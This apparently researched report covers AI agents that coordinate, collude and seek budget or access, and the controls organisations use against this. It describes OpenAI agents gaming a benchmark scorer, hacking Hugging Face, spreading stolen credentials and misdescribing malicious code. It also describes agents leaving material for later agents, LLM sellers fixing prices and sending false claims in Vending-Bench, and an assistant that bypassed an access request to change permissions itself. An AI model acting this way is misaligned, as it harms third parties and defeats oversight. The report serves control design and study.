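Two METR employees and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and nearly all the evidence comes from 7 to 13 July. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, apart from the removals it points out.

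The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. These analyst agents made mistakes, such as inventing differences between two sets of data, and the investigators were sometimes slow to notice. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One failed to make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under a misleading description. A second analyst thought the first might have overstated how serious the conduct was, partly because other agents on the board had approved it. Those agents were working towards the same goal, so their approval was not an independent check.

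METR found no case in which the analysts had lied, but could not rule it out. The message count is fairly reliable because it comes from the stored messages. Judgements about what the agents wanted, or how skilfully they cooperated, depend more on the analysts' summaries, which METR warns may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

### Material left for later agents

The 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's July tests also included cooperation between agents. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had created. AISI found that later agents discovered and used this material.

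Agents do not have to run at the same time to combine their permissions. A daily limit on their total activity resets each morning, but an account that yesterday's agent opened may still exist, and may give today's agent access that its own operator never granted. When an agent's task ends, its operator could delete everything the agent created inside the company, but would need another company's help to remove what it left on a public site.

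This evidence is limited and comes from unusual conditions. All the agents were attempting similar exercises, so anything one left behind was likely to be useful to the next. AISI cautions that it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Agents that order office supplies in different cities would have less reason to search for one another's notes.

### Sellers that avoid a price war

The agents in these incidents exchanged written messages, but sellers can respond to one another through prices alone. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language models set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. After each period, each seller saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The two could communicate only through their prices. The researchers instructed each seller to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

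The main experiment used GPT-4 with two sets of instructions, and 21 runs of each. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated one of the two with GPT-5.2. The table gives the results on a scale where each unit costs the seller $1:

| | Price | Profit per seller and period |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive outcome | $1.47 | $22.29 |
| GPT-5.2 sellers, average | $1.79 | $27.19 |
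| One owner controls both sellers | $1.92 | $33.75 |

At the competitive price, neither seller could gain by changing its own price for a single period. At $1.79 a unit, a purchasing agent with a $500 cap could buy 279 units without exceeding the cap, 18% fewer than the 340 it could buy at the competitive price.

The demand formula shows why a seller might keep its price high. The number of units it sells is

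units sold = 100 × A ÷ (A + B + 1)

where A = e^((2 − own price) ÷ 0.25), B is the same expression with the rival's price, and the 1 represents customers who buy from neither. If both sellers charge $1.92 and one cuts its price to $1.66, its profit rises from about $34 to $41 for that period. If the other responds and both end up at the competitive price, each earns about $22 from then on. The cut gains about $7 once and then loses more than $11 in every period that the price war lasts.

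Fish and colleagues tested whether concern about price wars affected prices. They reset runs to an earlier point and replaced a seller's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, taken from another run. The seller then set substantially higher prices. On average, sellers also cut or raised their prices when a rival did. People who want to keep prices high behave in much the same way, but the sellers did so without needing an agreement or any goal beyond their own profit.

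The wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. Instructions that repeated the importance of profit brought total profits close to what a single owner of both firms would earn, while instructions that mentioned the extra sales from undercutting led to lower prices. In a related auction experiment, bidders kept 11.5% of the item's value as profit when their instructions pointed out that lower bids cost less, but only 0.6% when the instructions pointed out that higher bids win more often. An operator can therefore reduce prices by rewording the instructions, without changing any permissions, though it may have little reason to, since it earns more when prices are high.

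Differences between sellers can also make high prices harder to sustain. In an example from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), one seller could see its rival's prices in full and tested a higher price. The rival kept its price unchanged, and the first seller began undercutting. But when Fish and colleagues gave two sellers different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price, and the seller whose instructions mentioned undercutting earned more.

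### Vending machines that exchange emails

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena in which four agents typically run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and is scored on its own profit. The agents can email each other, trade goods and send each other money.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails from 20 such years, involving 13 models. The agents had no instructions for or against collusion or deception. A language model labelled 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. Most of these contained false claims, so the 12.6% is not a rate of price-fixing. In one email that did propose price-fixing,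 Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to Gemini 3 Pro that they charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

The odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high when the other party had just sent a misaligned email. If 12% of replies were misaligned otherwise, about 18% would be misaligned after such an email. The study was observational, so it can't show that one email caused the next. It also counted proposals whether or not anyone acted on them. Li and colleagues compare this to antitrust law, under which an agreement to fix prices is a violation even if the parties never carry it out.

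Later models have varied in how much they collude on prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than earlier models had. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly range from just under half to about 90%.

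AI agents can agree to fix prices and then break the agreement. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechFeed, it finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, but TechFeed reports that figure as Opus 5's average when it ran a machine without competitors. One contest can't show whether breaking the agreement helped GPT-5.6 Sol win.

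A company could prevent explicit proposals like these by stopping its pricing agent from emailing competitors. That would not prevent the behaviour that Fish and colleagues found, because a pricing agent has to set prices and usually has to know what others charge. The company may still be responsible for the result. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official's warning to businesses that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

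### Why the OpenAI agents cooperated

METR's findings suggest several simpler explanations for the OpenAI agents' cooperation than a lasting common goal or a loyalty to one another that would carry over to other work. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the specified way. An agent with an impossible task can't succeed alone, so it has reason to join a search for a general way to cheat even if it cares only about its own score. METR classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group.

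About 95% of the agents in the attack were also instances of a single internal research model. They often understood terse messages that should have been hard to follow without context, and METR suggests this may be because of what they implicitly had in common. Copies of one model can also reach the same idea separately, which can look like planning. For example, two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently within about five hours. Similarity between copies can't explain all of the cooperation, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined in too, and the vending machine agents proposed cartels to models from other companies.

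Training may also have contributed. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If so, an agent that found an assignment on the board may have treated it as a legitimate instruction. METR did not investigate this because it was outside the agreed scope.

Self-interest explains less well why some agents risked their own tasks to help the rest. Giving up a 1% chance of passing so that 300 others can each gain one percentage point makes sense only if the agent values their success as well as its own. METR found several agents that volunteered for such experiments or agreed after others pressed them. One had a very large budget left but believed it had disqualified itself by seeing the correct flag too early. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR also noticed no agents trying to benefit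 from the group's work without contributing to it.

I think this is reasonable evidence that the agents were willing to help other instances, at least when they thought they had little to lose, but much weaker evidence that they shared a goal beyond the benchmark. The agent that had sent hundreds of assignments seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face once others found no connection between its servers and the tasks. Some agents also refused to go along with the group. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but worried that this might be social engineering and asked the board for consent. Ethical objections stopped the plan, although many of the same agents were breaking into the company's servers.

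OpenAI had deactivated the main model by the time METR arrived, so the investigators couldn't run experiments to distinguish between these explanations. One useful test would give many instances solvable, unrelated tasks and check whether they still helped one another. Another would replace half the instances with a different company's model. The remedy an operator needs depends on the explanation. Repairing broken tasks removes one reason to cooperate, but if training has taught agents to follow other agents' requests, the company's forty purchasing instances could do so even when their tasks aren't broken.

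### Where coordination failed

The agents on the board adopted rules that let an agent own a shared file, ask the others to hold off, or veto a plan. Sometimes the rules worked. When the owner of one file stopped responding and the file disappeared, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file from its own copy. The owner later thanked that agent.

At other times, agents ignored requests to wait. One proposed a higher-stakes action, said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, and went ahead when nobody replied within about 40 seconds. Another found that someone had overwritten its work even though it had said to hold off. A third accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action on a machine. Some agents began signing their messages cryptographically to prevent such confusion, but at least one acted on a signed message without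 checking the signature.

The group also never found a general way to get past the scorer, its main goal, during the period that METR studied. METR finds it hard to say how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. An agent working alone might have submitted the correct flag on the first evening, because it would not have heard from hundreds of others that the scorer would reject it.

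The agents' poor coordination did little to protect Hugging Face, however. Even while they were overwriting one another's work, they were good at spreading stolen credentials and working attacks, which only required one agent to post them and the others to copy them. Managing a shared file is harder because agents must agree on who may change it and when.

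## How organisations check staff who seek more budget and access

The agents on OpenAI's message board made up rules about vetoes and shared files within days, and often ignored them. Companies have had much longer to develop rules for employees, who also lobby for bigger budgets, ask for access they may not need, and advise on decisions that affect them. Employees can do all of this without breaching access controls, so the checks companies use on them are a natural place to look for ways to check agents.

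### Lobbying inside a company

Economists use the term "influence activities" for employees' efforts to sway decisions such as who gets more budget. In 1988, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explained these efforts as rational behaviour by people who know things that the decision-maker doesn't. A department head usually knows best what the department could do with more money, but also stands to gain from getting it, and so has a reason to present the facts selectively. The company can't just ignore department heads, because it needs their knowledge. Milgrom and Roberts's 1990 paper, *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity*, considers the cost of influence alongside the cost of bargaining.

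One way to discourage staff from lobbying managers is to give managers less discretion. Milgrom (1988) argues in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* that because employment contracts rarely compensate people for later decisions that hurt them, employees will waste time trying to sway those decisions if changing jobs is difficult. A company should therefore limit managers' discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to employees but little to the company. For example, it could assign offices by length of service, so that nobody gains by arguing for the one with the best view.

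A fixed rule stops the lobbying but also discards useful information. Suppose a company has an extra $100,000 to divide among ten departments:

| How the company decides | Value of the spending | Staff time spent on lobbying | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| Each department argues its case at length | $150,000 | $40,000 | $110,000 |
| Each department submits one page | $140,000 | $10,000 | $130,000 |

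In this invented example, short requests are better than equal shares, which are better than unlimited lobbying. With different numbers, equal shares could be best.

If agents made the requests, the $40,000 would almost disappear, because an agent can write a long case in seconds, but someone would still have to read it. And if agents can make a weak case sound as good as a strong one, the manager's choices will be little better than an equal split.

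### Which route each check addresses

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies its rule on least privilege to users and to programs that act for them, so the rule already covers agents. NIST listed no changes to this rule or the one on separation of duties in its minor revision of August 2025.

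Separation of duties mainly addresses requests for more access, since it prevents an agent from approving its own requests. NIST asks organisations to write down which duties they need to separate and to set permissions accordingly. The people who administer access should not also administer the audits. Violations can span several systems, so a company has to check those systems together. For example, a purchasing agent might have permission to place orders in one system and confirm deliveries in another, and each permission would look harmless on its own. NIST claims only that separation reduces the risk of abuse "without collusion", so it is a weak defence against agents that work together.

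Two-person approval, which NIST calls dual authorization, makes persuasion harder because the requester has to convince both people. It helps less if the second person's judgment isn't independent of the first's. In the purchasing example, an independent second signatory cut expected reach to $1,000. With a second signatory who signed 60% of whatever the first had signed, it would be $3,500. NIST suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation might also limit attachment, since a new approver has had less time to grow fond of an agent.

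Fixed budget rounds limit both repeated requests and persuasion. If a company considers increases only once a quarter, an agent can't ask on ten different days, and the manager has to compare its request with all the others. But some needs can't wait three months, so the company will probably have to allow exceptions, and agents may then lobby for those instead.

Expiring grants can keep limits from staying high after a good record has raised them. NIST recommends that systems remove temporary accounts automatically after a set time rather than at an administrator's convenience. If Claude Code's standing rules worked this way, a developer's permission for all Python commands might lapse at the end of the day. But grants become permanent in effect if someone renews each one without reviewing it.

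In a periodic access review, a reviewer checks whether each permission that hasn't expired is still necessary and removes those that nobody can justify. NIST lets the organisation decide how often to do this. If the need for a permission ends at a random time, a yearly review will leave the permission in place for another six months on average, and a quarterly review for about six weeks. A review of permissions won't reveal that a buyer follows every recommendation an agent makes. To find that out, the reviewer would also have to count how often people agree with the agent.

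Independent advice and audits are checks on biased advice. A buyer can ask someone with no stake in the order before choosing a supplier, and an auditor can look for bias across many orders. An auditor can also add up what a group of agents has spent to check whether a limit on their total spending is working. But audits usually happen after the money has been spent.

### Fraud losses with and without checks

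Much of the evidence on these checks comes from fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects cases from its members, and ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 of them from 143 countries and territories. It compares organisations that had each of 18 controls with organisations that did not. Five of them are:

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
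|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory holidays | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |
| Employee support programmes | $80,000 | $125,000 | 12 months | 12 months |

These differences are probably larger than the effects of the controls. A code of conduct is unlikely to halve losses, and a support programme for employees is unlikely to cut them by a third. Organisations that have these things, or that hold surprise audits, are probably also better run in other ways. The figures on duration are somewhat more convincing, since an audit has an obvious way of ending a fraud early and a support programme does not. But organisations with a code of conduct also have shorter frauds, so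 even these figures must partly reflect good management.

The sample could also understate the benefit of controls, because it contains only discovered frauds and omits any that a control prevented.

ACFE gives no such comparison for separation of duties or two-person approval. The closest evidence is that the median loss was $55,000 when one person committed the fraud and $324,000 when three or more colluded. This is consistent with these checks working against individuals and failing against groups, although a large fraud may simply need more people. In 19% of cases, the main weakness was that someone had overridden an existing control.

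Long service did not guarantee honesty either. Dishonest employees in their first year caused a median loss of $50,000, compared with $200,000 for those with more than ten years' service. Long-serving employees often hold more senior posts, which give them more opportunity to cause losses. An agent gains opportunity in the same way if its limits rise with its track record.

These fraud figures don't measure lobbying. ACFE defines occupational fraud as deliberate misuse of an employer's resources for personal enrichment, which doesn't cover an employee who sincerely asks for too large a budget and may not cover an agent that does the same. The figures make it plausible that checks reduce losses, but an operator can't use them to estimate how much a particular check would reduce an agent's influence.

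### Official guidance on agents

NIST has begun to adapt its advice to AI agents. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST received more than 600 responses, and in October it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

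According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should become involved when the stakes rise. The system should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and record its actions in a log the agent can't alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't yet meet every principle, and it hasn't yet published its practical guide.

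NIST has also warned against relying too heavily on human approval. The Japanese technology site @IT reports that an August post by the agency compared approval fatigue to habitually accepting every login prompt on one's phone. As an alternative, the post describes having a person approve a "flight plan" in advance that sets the range of actions the agent may take. This fits the data from Claude Code, whose users rejected plans much more often than individual commands. But someone would still have to decide how much money to include in a purchasing agent's flight plan, and the agent might supply the arguments for that decision too.

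### A request for a larger cloud budget

Suppose an agent prepares sales reports and may spend $1,000 a month on cloud computing. In early November, it asks for $4,000 a month because it has to reprocess several years of records by the end of the month. If it emailed its manager 300 words of good reasons, the manager might raise the cap and forget to lower it again. Over a year, that would allow $36,000 of extra spending.

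With the checks in place, the agent can file a request but isn't permitted to change its cap. It must give the purpose, the amount and an end date. An engineer who doesn't use the agent's reports then estimates the cost from the company's own records, without seeing the agent's argument or the amount it requested. According to these records, 12,000 files remain and the last 3,000 cost $450 to process, or 15 cents each. The engineer therefore expects the job to cost $1,800, and recommends $2,000 to leave a margin.

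The manager reads this estimate first and then the agent's reasons, which may include something the records don't, such as that the older files are in a format that takes longer to process. If so, the engineer can test this on a hundred of the older files and revise the estimate. Anthropic's classifier never receives the agent's explanations, so it can't use them to revise its assessment.

The manager approves $2,000 for this job until 30 November. A separate program, the only one with permission to change budgets, reads the amount from the approval record, not from anything the agent has written. It makes the money available only to the reprocessing job. The company can lose at most $2,000 on the grant. On 1 December, the program automatically withdraws whatever remains, and at the next access review somebody compares the actual cost with the estimate.

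Parts of this arrangement follow a design by Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for companies. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, he describes a test of an assistant that was supposed to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly, without being told to. Vuppala attributes this to eagerness to help.

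In Vuppala's design, the application blocks such a change whatever the reason, and the agent offers to ask a backup approver if the company has named one. The cloud request could run into the same problem if the manager were on holiday in the last week of November. Vuppala recommends testing the design before using it, by giving the agent an urgent request and checking that nobody's permissions change when the agent tries to grant access on its own. He gives no figures on how well the design works in practice.

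Even records that the agent didn't write may depend on what it did. If it processed the first 3,000 files with slow code, each one cost more than necessary, and the engineer's estimate will be too high. Employees can cause the same problem by spending their whole budget early in the year so that it looks too small. The engineer could check the estimate by processing a few files with a different program and comparing the costs.

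### Where the comparison with staff fails

Separation of duties works best when the second person makes different mistakes from the first, but copies of one model may make the same mistakes. Suppose two instances check every request and each misses 10% of the bad requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of bad requests will get past both. If the second instance repeats 80% of the first one's misses, 8% will get past both, which is little better than a single check. NIST's rule refers to dividing work among "different individuals or roles", so a company might think it had complied by giving two copies of a model different roles. A person or a model from another developer would be a better second checker, though the Claude Code tests suggest that even people and models overlook many of the same things.

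Agents can also request budget and access far more often than employees do. An employee might request a larger budget twice a year. If forty instances of an agent each made five requests a day, and each request took three minutes to check, the checks would take ten hours a day. Requiring two approvers would double that to twenty, and approvers would check each request less carefully as they grew tired of them.

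Employees lobby less than they otherwise might because it takes them away from other work. An agent's requests take so little effort that the company has to set a limit itself. It could allow each instance two requests a month, which would reduce the total from 200 a day to fewer than three. A stricter quota would save more time, but it might also prevent an agent from reporting a real need.

An approver may also ask an AI model for advice about an agent's request. If the agent runs on the same model, the advice may support the request on the same grounds. Approvals from two managers who both consult that model would then be less independent. Approvers seem likely to consult AI often, since most of the doctors in the Pakistani trial consulted ChatGPT when they could. As with buyers, it would help if approvers recorded their own answer before consulting the model.

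Employees also have more to lose than agents. In ACFE's cases, employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators and referred 54% of cases to law enforcement. An employee who inflates a request can expect similar treatment if the deception is serious enough. An operator can shut an agent down, but there is little reason to assume this would deter the next instance. The operator can, however, hold the agent's human owner responsible, which gives that person a reason to supervise it properly.

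A company that replaces a department with agents also loses the people who might have reported a problem. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's sample, almost three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. An operator could instruct agents to report one another, but this may not be reliable, because most of the agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face.

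### What is easier with agents

An employee can argue for a bigger budget over lunch without leaving a record, but a company can require an agent to send every request through one system that logs it in full. NIST recommends logging anyone's use of special privileges. With an agent, the company can also log the arguments that led someone to grant them. If a manager later regrets an approval, an auditor can see exactly what the manager read.

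The company can also repeat a request under different conditions, which it can't do with an employee. It could restart the cloud agent with the same instructions but only 3,000 files left to process. At 15 cents each, these should cost $450. If the agent still asked for $4,000 a month, its requests would be a poor guide to what it needs, whatever the cause. The manager could use a series of such tests to judge how far to trust the agent's figures.

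Strict rules probably also cause less trouble with agents than with employees. In Milgrom's account, employees lobby partly because contracts don't compensate them for decisions that go against them. A company that refuses too many requests may also lose good staff to a competitor. Agents don't need compensation and won't resign, so a company can refuse their requests more freely, as long as the work still gets done.

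A complete log is useful only if someone reads it, and METR's investigators needed AI agents to get through the OpenAI transcripts. But an auditor can discover a common problem from a random sample. If one request in twenty contained a false claim, an auditor who checked every claim in 60 randomly chosen requests against the company's own records would find at least one false claim about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).
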